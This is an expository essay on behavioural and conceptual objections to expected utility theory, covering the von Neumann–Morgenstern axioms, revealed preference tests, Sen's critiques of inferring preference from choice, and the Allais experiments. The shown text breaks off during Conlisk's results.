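# Behavioural objections to expected utility theory and what they mean for models of rational agents

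## Expected utility, preference and choice

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and in much of philosophy. Each possible outcome of an option has a utility, a number representing how much the agent wants it. The option's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, and a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind for gambles in 1738. The modern theory dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from a few conditions on an agent's preferences.

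Since then, psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have gathered much evidence that people do not choose in this way, and philosophers have asked whether people even have the kind of preferences the theory requires. Behavioural objections are those that start from findings about how people choose or how their brains work. How much they weaken the theory depends on what one wants it for and what one takes a preference to be.

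In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to leave her home town and live on a boat for a year. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. A year on the boat has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should go. The calculation is easy once the utilities are given, but it is harder to explain where they come from.

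### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from preferences. A preference here is a ranking of one option over another. If an agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as A, she is indifferent between them. The options include lotteries, which yield one prize with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and a prize may itself be a lottery. Four axioms constrain the ranking.

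Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This looks harmless when the options are investment portfolios, but less so when they are very unlike each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people learning to read versus two more people living to sixty, which many of us could not rank.

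Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the agent's preferences are also complete, the agent can rank all the options from worst to best, with ties allowed.

Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked worst, middle and best, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between the middle option for sure and a lottery on the best and the worst. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble with even a tiny chance of it. People sometimes object that no odds could make it worth risking their lives for $10, but the encyclopedia points out that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

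The last axiom, independence, is that a preference between two gambles does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday must also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, because the chance of Cardiff is the same in both. People regularly violate this axiom in experiments, even though it seems obvious.

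### Building a utility scale

If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, the options can be assigned numbers that preserve their ranking. Averages of these numbers are not meaningful, because renumbering the options can change which average is higher without changing any preference between the options. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of prizes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the top prize from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

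Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used gambles to measure the distance between options, which a ranking alone does not give. The Stanford entry illustrates this with the three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. She can have Bangkok for certain, or a ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and otherwise sends her to Amsterdam. She takes Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is 60%, takes the ticket if it is 90%, and is indifferent at 75%. Bangkok's utility is therefore 0.75. If she is indifferent between a fourth destination, Dublin, and the ticket when it gives a 40% chance of Cardiff, Dublin's utility is 0.4.

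| Destination | Chance of Cardiff she finds equally good | Utility | Utility on a second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Dublin | 40% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Bangkok | 75% | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 100% | 1 | 5 |

So far the numbers only record her answers, but we can also use them to work out what she should choose in a new case, such as Dublin for certain against a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. The toss has expected utility 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, which is less than Dublin's 0.4, so she should choose Dublin.

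The axioms imply that she prefers Dublin to the coin toss. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so by independence she can swap one for the other inside the coin toss. The toss is then equivalent to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, assuming that she cares only about overall probabilities and not about how many stages the lottery has. Dublin is as good to her as a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Independence also implies that she prefers the 40% chance to the 37.5% chance, so by transitivity she prefers Dublin to the toss. If she takes the coin toss and her tastes have not changed, she has violated an axiom. The general proof also replaces every outcome with an equally good chance of the best outcome and then compares the chances.

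Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying given axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The last column of the table multiplies each utility by 4 and adds 1, and it describes the traveller's preferences equally well. We therefore cannot say that she likes Bangkok nearly twice as much as Dublin, since that ratio is different on the second scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, so we can say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We also cannot compare her 0.75 with another traveller's, because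 one of them may love Cardiff while the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. This does not imply that she calculates expected utilities or that her brain contains a utility function. The theorem applies as fully to someone who picks holidays by habit, if those habits fit the axioms, as to someone who uses a spreadsheet. As Thoma stresses, preferences that fit the expected utility description may fit other descriptions too, so the theorem alone gives no reason to think that the utilities in this description measure how strongly the agent desires each outcome.

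Decision theorists disagree about what utility is. Realists take it to be something psychological, usually strength of desire, which an agent has whether or not her preferences obey the axioms. Constructivists take it to be only a convenient summary of her preferences. For a constructivist, an agent who obeys the axioms already maximises expected utility, and one who does not has no utility function to maximise. The advice to maximise expected utility therefore amounts to advice to have preferences that obey the axioms. The representation theorem does not settle whether anyone ought to obey them, or what anyone ought to want, since a saint and a miser can both satisfy the axioms.

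Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which suits a lottery ticket better than a decision about a boat, where nobody states the odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed that limit with a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The basic idea is that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. Savage's version needs more axioms and a much larger set of options, some of them bizarre, such as an act that brings the same happy outcome whatever happens, even if the world ends tomorrow.

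### Revealed preference

The traveller answered questions about her preferences, but economists mostly have only records of what people bought. By the 1930s they had given up on measuring utility and worked with rankings of goods instead. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even this approach showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", since nobody could observe a ranking either. He proposed stating the theory's restrictions directly in terms of purchases. His article led to the revealed preference approach, which derives preferences from choices alone.

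Its best-known restriction is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for apples and bread. In the first week, apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. The next week, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, again for $10, when the old basket would have cost $8. She has now revealed a preference for each basket over the other, which the weak axiom forbids. If she had instead bought 1 apple and 8 loaves in the second week, her choices would not conflict, because that basket would have cost $17 in the first week, more than she had to spend.

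In the version for menus without prices, a person who picks A from a menu of A, B and C must not pick B when only A and B are on offer. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the formal result that if someone picks one option from every possible menu drawn from a finite set, her picks maximise some ranking exactly when they meet this condition.

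With prices and budgets, the weak axiom does not rule out all circular preferences, because it compares baskets only two at a time. A shopper might spend $2 on one piece of fruit each week. In week one apples cost $2, pears $1 and oranges $3, and she buys an apple. In week two pears cost $2, oranges $1 and apples $3, and she buys a pear. In week three oranges cost $2, apples $1 and pears $3, and she buys an orange. No two weeks contradict each other. She chose an apple over a pear in week one, for example, but when she bought a pear in week two she could not afford an apple. Yet she has revealed a preference for apples over pears, pears over oranges and oranges over apples. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out such circles of any length. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Houthakker thereby showed that restrictions on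 choice and the older theory of rankings have the same implications for consumer demand.

Sydney Afriat's contribution in 1967 was practical. Houthakker had shown that a suitable utility function exists; Afriat showed how to construct one from a finite list of purchases. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, set out the test. For each week t, look for a utility level U(t) and a positive number λ(t), roughly the value of an extra dollar that week, such that for every pair of weeks s and t:

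U(t) − U(s) ≤ λ(s) × (cost of week t's basket at week s's prices − what she spent in week s)

Some utility function accounts for all the purchases if and only if such numbers exist (leaving aside a function so flat that it would account for anything). For the shopper with the apples and bread, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions, so each basket's utility would have to be lower than the other's, which is impossible. A computer can run the same check on thousands of purchases by linear programming.

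Passing the test does not show what a shopper's utility function is. Many different functions usually fit the same data, and Crawford and De Rock's illustration, which uses a single purchase, is consistent with very different tastes. The test also involves no gambles, so it ranks baskets but does not produce the kind of scale that the traveller's answers did. Consistent choices may also have little to do with what the person wants. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who knows what makes him happy but, through some fault in his make-up, always picks whatever makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of his real one. Amartya Sen raised a related doubt in 1973 about whether choices reveal preferences at all.

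Samuelson is usually said to have set out to rid economics of utility, but the lasting product of his programme is a set of tools for building utility functions. Economists now routinely estimate these functions from observed choices and use them to predict new ones.

### Three uses of the theory

Economists use expected utility theory to describe how people choose, such as why they buy insurance. Philosophers and statisticians use it to say how people ought to choose. Designers of artificial agents use it to specify what they build or to model what they might end up building. Abram Demski's reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human purposes, lists the same four axioms.

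An objection to one use of expected utility theory need not apply to the others. If an experiment shows that most people violate independence, it counts against an economist who predicted otherwise. Someone who treats the axiom as a standard of rationality can reply that people also make mistakes in long division, though it is disputed whether this reply is good enough. The result may not matter to an engineer writing a program to place bets. Other objections challenge the standard but not the predictions. In Sartre's story, a young man must choose between looking after his sick mother and joining the French Resistance, and many philosophers think he could be fully rational and still have no preference between them. If they are right, completeness fails as a standard of rationality, but predictions about what shoppers will buy next month are unaffected.

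The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats the rival standards of rationality separately from the descriptive theories that economists developed because people do not conform to expected utility theory. Thoma distinguishes two normative uses of the theory, as a test of whether a choice was rational and as a method for making choices. It could succeed as a test but fail as a method if people who try to calculate expected utilities do worse than people who follow a simple rule of thumb. The objection that nobody can do the calculations counts only against using the theory as a method.

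The uses of expected utility theory are not independent. Anyone who infers a person's beliefs and desires from her choices by treating her as an expected utility maximiser needs her to obey the axioms most of the time. If people often violate the axioms, the theory fails for this purpose as well as for describing behaviour. The same problem affects an artificial agent designed to learn what people want by watching what they do.

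"Behavioural" and "behaviourist" are also easily confused. Behavioural objections draw on findings about behaviour or the brain, while a behaviourist theory reduces preference to behaviour, so that preferring tea to coffee just is choosing tea in certain circumstances where coffee is available. Revealed preference does not have to be behaviourist. Beck distinguishes the research programme that Samuelson began, the claim that economists should admit no evidence except choices, and the claim that preferences are nothing but patterns in choice. Only the last is behaviourism, and Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, rejects it while accepting that knowledge of preferences rests in the end on observed choices. Samuelson himself may not have been a behaviourist. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews his early papers and concludes that from about the middle of 1938 he advocated ordinal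 utility, which only ranks options.

Behavioural economists are closer to being the behaviourists' opponents, since they use psychology to widen the evidence beyond choices. Yet their findings are often used against behaviourist theories, and how much a finding counts can depend on the theory it is used against. Suppose people facing a hard choice say that they have no preference, and then pick something because they must. What they say is evidence against completeness if a preference is a judgement, but not if a preference is a pattern in choice, because they still made a choice.

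## Sen's argument that choice does not reveal preference

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that nobody can infer preferences from choices without making assumptions about the chooser's mind, and that even perfectly consistent choices may not show what a person prefers or what is good for her. He developed the argument in papers published in 1977, 1993 and 1997.

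Sen's argument is conceptual. He asked what follows from the fact that somebody chose one thing over another, and tested the answers on invented cases, without running experiments. These cases only have to be possible to count against defining preference by choice, but they don't show how often choice and preference differ in real life.

### Explaining behaviour by behaviour

Like Samuelson, the economist Ian Little wanted a theory of the consumer without utility. In 1949 he hoped to explain behaviour by referring only to behaviour (quoted in Baccelli 2013, *Le comportement et le concept de choix*).

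Sen asked why anyone should believe the weak axiom. Most people would find it odd if a person picked A from a menu that includes B, then picked B over A from a smaller menu. In Sen's view, this seems odd because we picture a chooser who has a ranking and takes whatever is highest on it. So the axiom, which was supposed to replace talk of preference, seems reasonable only because we already have preference in mind.

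Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". Choices by themselves can't contradict each other as statements can. Two choices would amount to a contradiction only if one meant that A is better than B and the other that B is better than A, and a choice has no such meaning until we add that the person picks what she thinks better. To call a pattern of choices inconsistent, we need something from outside the choices, such as the person's objectives or values. Sen answered yes to the title question of his later essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012).

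A defender of revealed preference can reply that the axioms are hypotheses, which evidence can support even if intuition can't. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, thought the evidence thin and hard to gather. Someone who chooses fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday may want variety, so the change need not be a reversal of preference. If the observer waits longer between choices, the person's tastes may have changed. Sen knew of very few systematic tests of people's everyday consistency. He guessed that if economists were polled, some would call the theory unfalsifiable, some falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some plainly false. More evidence is available now, since economists can run Afriat's test on thousands of purchases. But the test measures how often shoppers obey the axioms, and doesn't explain why breaking one is a mistake.

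Sen also objected that the theory is circular. If economists explain behaviour by preferences and define preferences by behaviour, they have what he called a "remarkably mute theory". He granted Samuelson that the theory is not empty, because people's choices can violate its consistency requirement. Economists can also derive a good deal about demand from it, but they can't use it to explain why the shopper wanted apples.

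Looking back on his 1973 paper, Sen wrote that revealed preference "presumes both too little and too much". It presumes too little because we have other evidence about what people prefer and what is good for them, including what they tell us. Sen recalled an English literature exam at Calcutta University that asked candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say which they would choose, as if choosing between the characters were the only way to understand them. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

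### Two prisoners who keep quiet

The prisoner's dilemma shows how people's choices can be a misleading guide to their preferences. The police hold two suspects, Ann and Bob, in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. They will never meet again, and each wants the shortest possible sentence.

| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays silent** | 1 year each | Ann 10 years, Bob free |
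| **Ann confesses** | Ann free, Bob 10 years | 5 years each |

If Bob stays silent, Ann goes free by confessing and serves a year by staying silent. If he confesses, she serves five years by confessing and ten by staying silent. So confessing gives her a shorter sentence whatever Bob does, and the same is true for him. If both confess for this reason, they serve five years each, when they could have served one year each by both staying silent.

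Now suppose that Ann and Bob both stay silent because they think it wrong to inform on a partner. Neither cares about the other's sentence, and both dislike prison as much as before. Each serves a year. An economist who infers Ann's preferences from her choice must conclude that she prefers a year in prison for both of them to freedom for her and ten years for Bob. But she prefers the second outcome, and would have been glad if a clerical error had brought it about.

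Her silence fits at least two rankings that she doesn't have:

| Ann's ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she has | Ann free, Bob 10 | 1 each | 5 each | Ann 10, Bob free | Confess whatever Bob does |
| One that fits her choice | 1 each | Ann free, Bob 10 | 5 each | Ann 10, Bob free | Stay silent if Bob does |
| Another that fits her choice | 1 each | Ann 10, Bob free | Ann free, Bob 10 | 5 each | Stay silent whatever Bob does |

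Ann and Bob each satisfy their real preferences better when they both act as if they had different ones. An economist who inferred their preferences from their choices would be wrong about both their motives and their welfare.

Some game theorists, notably Ken Binmore, reply that the story misdescribes the game. In their usage the payoffs already include everything that moves a player, so if Ann stays silent when she could have gone free, her payoffs were never those of a prisoner's dilemma. This usage is consistent and does no harm in proving theorems. But payoffs defined this way only record what Ann did, so they can't explain it. They also give no reason to think she is better off in prison. Sen had already made this point about utility in general. Once economists define utility by choice, anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximise her own utility, whether she is an egoist,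 "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant".

Choices are still some evidence of preference. Someone who keeps buying pears when apples cost the same probably likes pears more. But this inference assumes that she isn't following a principle or social rule, and her purchases alone don't establish that.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen begins *Rational Fools* by asking why the economist Francis Edgeworth built his theory on an assumption he believed to be false. Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest, but he thought that actual people were mostly "impure" egoists. Sen's explanation was partly that economists had inherited the question of whether selfish people trading in markets could produce a good result for all. Anyone who takes up that question has to assume selfish people, whether or not they are realistic.

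Sen challenged this picture by distinguishing two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone is torturing other people makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Avoiding the news could help someone who only wanted to stop feeling sick, but not someone who wanted to stop the torture.

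Standard theory can easily accommodate sympathy by making one person's welfare depend partly on another's. Sen described acting from sympathy as in an important sense egoistic, because the sympathetic person is pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, adds that sympathy need not involve action, since we can be glad of a friend's good luck without having caused it, and that people who help out of sympathy need not be aiming to maximise their own welfare.

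Commitment is harder to accommodate. Sen first defined it as choosing an act that one expects to leave one worse off than an available alternative. That definition is too narrow, because someone who keeps a promise out of commitment may also benefit from keeping it. Peacock concludes that a choice is committed because of the reason for it, not its expected effect on the chooser's welfare. If so, an observer who knew exactly how each option would affect Ann's welfare might still be unable to tell whether she had acted from commitment.

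Sen's story of two boys and two apples shows why the distinction matters. One boy lets the other choose first between a large apple and a small one, and the other takes the large one. The first boy protests that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The other replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. This reply is fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one. If he would have taken it out of good manners, he has lost something, even though he would have made the same choice.

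The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists can allow for all this and keep a single ranking. He would use "preference" only for a person's ranking of options all things considered, and treat self-interest, sympathy, manners and principles as influences on that ranking. On his usage Ann prefers to stay silent, the polite boy prefers to take the small apple, and neither chooses against their preferences. This is partly a dispute about a word, since Hausman and Sen agree that people sometimes choose what leaves them worse off. Hausman's usage has the advantage that one ranking guides choice, but satisfying someone's preferences may then not be good for her, so economists need separate evidence to draw conclusions about welfare.

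Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out a finer division that helps to locate what remains of the disagreement. The usual model of economic man combines three assumptions, which Sen called self-centred welfare, self-welfare goal and self-goal choice:

- A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances.
- Her only goal is her own welfare.
- Only her own goals guide her choices.

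Gary Becker's economic models of altruism drop self-centred welfare and keep the rest. Hausman's ranking can also do without self-welfare goal, since a person may rank options by things other than her own good. Sen objected most to self-goal choice, but his case against it is less secure, because a critic can always count keeping a promise among the promiser's goals. According to Osmani, Sen answers that people often keep commitments because they feel they ought to, and that the satisfaction of having kept them does not explain this. This plausibly explains why people keep promises, but it leaves open whether we should describe keeping one as a goal.

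Sen also objected that the standard theory has too little structure. It gives each person one ranking, which economists use to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what should happen and her actual choices. The rational fool of the title is someone who does not distinguish between these things. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's description of the purely economic man as "close to being a social moron".

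As a remedy, he proposed rankings of rankings. Ann might judge the last ranking in the table above to be the morally best one to have, the middle one the next best, and her own the worst. Similarly, a person can wish she liked vegetarian food more. With this extra layer, the theory can describe someone who falls short of her own standards, which a single ranking can't do. But a ranking of rankings does not determine what she will do. Ann may admire the last ranking and confess anyway. To predict her choice, we would also need to know how strongly the higher ranking influences her, which Sen's formal device doesn't include.

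### The last apple

In the prisoner's dilemma, the choices are consistent but misleading about the players' preferences. Sen's 1993 paper describes cases in which a sensible person's choices look inconsistent. In the best-known case, dinner guests pass around a basket of fruit.

| In the basket | Her options | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | Nothing, apple 1 | Nothing |
| Two apples | Nothing, apple 1, apple 2 | Apple 1 |

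She reveals a preference for apple 1 over nothing when the basket holds two apples, and for nothing over apple 1 when it holds only that apple. These choices violate the weak axiom, and no single ranking of the three options produces both. Yet her behaviour isn't odd, because she likes apples but doesn't want to take the last one.

How she ranks two options depends on what else is on offer, which is called menu dependence. In Sen's view she is still maximising, because she has a clear ranking for each menu and chooses the option she ranks highest. Osmani concludes that people can reverse a choice without reversing a preference.

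Such cases need not be isolated. Baccelli extends one of Sen's variations to a guest who likes cake but politely takes the second-largest slice on the tray. If the slices are numbered from smallest to largest, he takes slice 1 from slices 1 and 2, slice 2 from slices 1 to 3, and slice 3 from slices 1 to 4. Each added slice brings a new violation, although he is following one simple rule.

Menu dependence can also arise because the menu gives the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how an ordinary ranking can explain this. She likes tea in a house without cocaine best, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine, and cocaine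 least. When the invitation mentions only tea, she doesn't know which kind of house it is, and she may think the risk worth taking. Once the acquaintance mentions cocaine, she knows the house has it, so she stays at home.

Baccelli thinks this example is much weaker than the apple because it depends on the order of events. If she had heard the offer of cocaine first, she would also have refused a later invitation to tea alone, and her choices would have been consistent. The usual condition applies to a set of menus, not a sequence, so he reads it as concerning someone who has already learned all she could from the menus. This reply works if all the menus belong to one real situation. But if each menu is a separate hypothetical situation, as Baccelli allows one might think, she has a different host to worry about in each. Either way, expected utility theory can accommodate someone who chooses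 differently after learning something. The guest with the apple, however, learned nothing from the second apple that would change her mind about the first.

### What a finer description costs

The standard reply to the apple example is to describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different outcomes. The guest prefers taking an apple and leaving another to taking none, and prefers taking none to taking the last one. Her choices all follow this single ranking, so the inconsistency disappears. The cake eater is even easier to redescribe, because if we list the slices by their size rank on the tray, he always takes the second-largest.

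It is hard to know where this redescription of options should stop. If economists may always write the menu into the description of an option, no option ever appears on two menus, and nobody can violate the weak axiom. Someone who took apples on a whim would satisfy it as easily as the polite guest. Sen anticipated this reply and thought it hopeless as a way to secure consistency between menus, because the descriptions would change with the menu when they were supposed to stay fixed.

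Some redescriptions leave more to test than others. If we list the slices by rank, the guest who takes the second-largest of four and then the largest of two still violates the condition. Under the finer description of the apples, the two baskets share only the option of taking nothing, so there is nothing to test between them. A basket of three apples would restore a test, because the guest could again take an apple and leave one.

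We could also limit which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care whether anyone else will get an apple, so taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking one of several. It would be hard to justify caring whether the apple is taken on a Tuesday. This restriction keeps the axiom from becoming empty, but it relies on a judgement about which preferences are rational, which nobody could derive from a record of choices.

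Baccelli reaches a similar conclusion by separating two claims in Sen's paper. The negative claim is that no formal condition of consistency holds for every rational chooser. The positive claim is that such conditions apply only given assumptions about preference. Baccelli doubts the negative claim, because in each of Sen's cases the chooser obeys the usual condition once we describe the options as she sees them. He thinks the same cases strengthen the positive claim. The polite guest might have a twin who makes the same choices and has the same beliefs but doesn't care about manners. Only the guest's choices make sense, and the two differ only in what they care about. So we need to know something about a person's preferences even to say what her options are.

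Even "the last apple" may be too coarse a description because, as Baccelli points out, the guest can take the last apple without rudeness if her host has already had some fruit. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to do without preferences. They can keep the axiom general only by describing the options finely, which requires them to refer to what the chooser cares about. I see no way to avoid this using observed choices alone.

 

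Redescription creates another problem for expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs a ranking of every pair of outcomes, including taking the last apple and taking an apple when one is left over. No basket offers her both. A host could toss a coin to decide which apple to hand her, but then she would not be taking it herself, and it was taking the last apple that was rude. She can tell us how she ranks the two outcomes, and a theorist who regards preferences as states of mind can use her answer, but a theorist who admits only choices has no evidence of her ranking.

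### Norms as constraints

Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and represent the norm separately, as a list of pairs. Each pair consists of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. In the apple example, the list has one pair, which forbids taking apple 1 when the only alternative is to take nothing. A person's choices are rational relative to the norm if there is a ranking of the options on which, from every menu, she chooses an allowed option at least as good as every other allowed option.

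With one apple in the basket, the norm allows the guest only to take nothing, so her choice doesn't show that she prefers nothing to the apple. With two, the norm allows every option, so taking apple 1 shows that she likes it at least as much as taking nothing. A ranking with both apples above nothing fits both choices. Bossert and Suzumura prove that such a ranking exists exactly when the choices meet a modified consistency condition: if a person's choices have revealed an allowed option to be at least as good as every allowed option on a menu, that option must be among those she chooses from the menu. When there are no prohibitions, their theory is the same as the ordinary one.

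Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on what the list may contain, so the problem of empty content returns. For any pattern of choices, however erratic, we can write down a norm that forbids everything the person didn't choose from each menu. Her choices then pass the test automatically. The test has content only if we learn the norm in some other way, for instance by asking her or by seeing what offends the other guests. Bossert and Suzumura accept Sen's point that choices alone can't settle whether someone is rational, and they show that economists can accept it and still use most of their formal tools.

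Menu dependence also matters for group choices. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The main formal result of Sen's 1993 paper is a version of that theorem that does not require the group's choices to be internally consistent, so giving up consistency is not enough to avoid the impossibility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses the apple example to argue for a different way to avoid it. What is fair between two policies may depend on what else is feasible, so a rule for combining preferences should be able to take that into account. One of the paper's axioms lets the menu matter but allows us to drop an option that is comparable to others on it. Together with the other axioms, this leads to a single rule, which adds up individual utilities.

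### The act of choosing

Sen himself used finer descriptions in his 1997 paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. Sen called the final seating arrangement the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes how that arrangement came about, particularly who chose it. If the guest has preferences over comprehensive outcomes, she can take a less comfortable chair and still be maximising.

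This brings Sen's position closer to that of his critics. He accepted that a reasonable person can maximise, as long as the theory allows her to care about how outcomes come about, but he did not accept that an observer could tell from her choice of chair what she was maximising. Someone who sees her walk past the best chair can't tell whether she is being polite or has a bad back.

Baccelli discusses another example from the same paper, in which a liberal reader under an authoritarian regime can choose the official newspaper, a dissident one or neither. He chooses the official one. When the government bans the dissident newspaper, he reads nothing, because he doesn't want anyone else to choose for him. These choices violate the usual consistency condition. Baccelli suggests that the reader cares about which menu he has. Offered a choice between menus, he would always take the one that includes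 the dissident newspaper, and those choices are consistent.

In the 1997 paper, Sen also loosens the idea of maximising. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is better. When preferences are complete, the maximal options are the same as the optimal ones, but when the person can't rank some of the options, there may be maximal options and no optimal one. Sen's illustration was Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. If the ass couldn't compare the haystacks, neither was optimal, but both were maximal, and starving was worse than either.

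Suppose someone has job offers in Oslo and Lisbon and can't rank them even after careful thought. She still can't rank them if the Oslo salary rises by £500, although she would rather have the Oslo job with the raise than without it. Her inability to rank the offers can't be indifference, because if she were indifferent between Lisbon and each version of the Oslo job, transitivity would make her indifferent between the two versions.

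She may now take Lisbon over Oslo with the raise, and on another occasion take Oslo without the raise over Lisbon. Each pick is maximal, meaning that she preferred no other available option to it. An economist who counts every choice as a preference would conclude that her preferences are circular: she prefers Lisbon to the better-paid Oslo job, that job to the worse-paid one, and the worse-paid one to Lisbon. The two preferences involving Lisbon are artefacts of having to pick something. Her choices alone don't distinguish a person with circular preferences from one who has no preference between Oslo and Lisbon.

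## Experiments on how people choose

Sen worked with invented cases, but since the 1950s experimenters have asked real people to make choices and counted their answers. Their experiments test different assumptions, some more basic than others. Someone who violates independence may still have a stable ranking of every option, while someone whose answers change with the wording of the question may not have a ranking at all.

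### The Allais problems

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices he had designed to challenge independence. They are easiest to compare if we imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

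A hundred million old francs would be worth about $3.25 million today. In the first choice, many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. In the second, many of the same people choose D over C because a 10% chance seems hardly worse than an 11% chance and D's prize is five times as large.

Independence rules out this pair of choices. Let G be a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, split each option into an 11% part and an 89% part, which gives the following argument:

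1. A is an 11% chance of 100 million and an 89% chance of 100 million.
2. B is an 11% chance of G and an 89% chance of 100 million.
3. The 89% part is the same in both, so by independence someone who prefers A to B must prefer 100 million for certain to G.
4. C is an 11% chance of 100 million and an 89% chance of nothing.
5. D is an 11% chance of G and an 89% chance of nothing.
6. The 89% part is again the same in both, so someone who prefers D to C must prefer G to 100 million for certain.
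7. Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other.

We can reach the same result with utilities. If winning nothing has utility 0, choosing A over B requires 0.11 × u(100) to be greater than 0.10 × u(500), and choosing D over C requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both conditions, so being cautious about money doesn't explain the pattern.

Allais also proposed a simpler pair of choices, now called the common ratio problem. In the version that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which is like having a 25% chance of getting to make the first choice. The independence axiom therefore implies that nobody's preference should change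 between the two.

### How common the Allais choices are

In 1989 the economist John Conlisk gave Allais's original problems, with hypothetical prizes of millions of dollars, to 236 students. Of these, 44% chose A and D, as Allais predicted, and 7% chose B and C, which violates independence in the opposite direction. The other half made choices consistent with independence. Conlisk then gave 212 students a version that presented the same gambles in three steps. Only 11% of them chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C.

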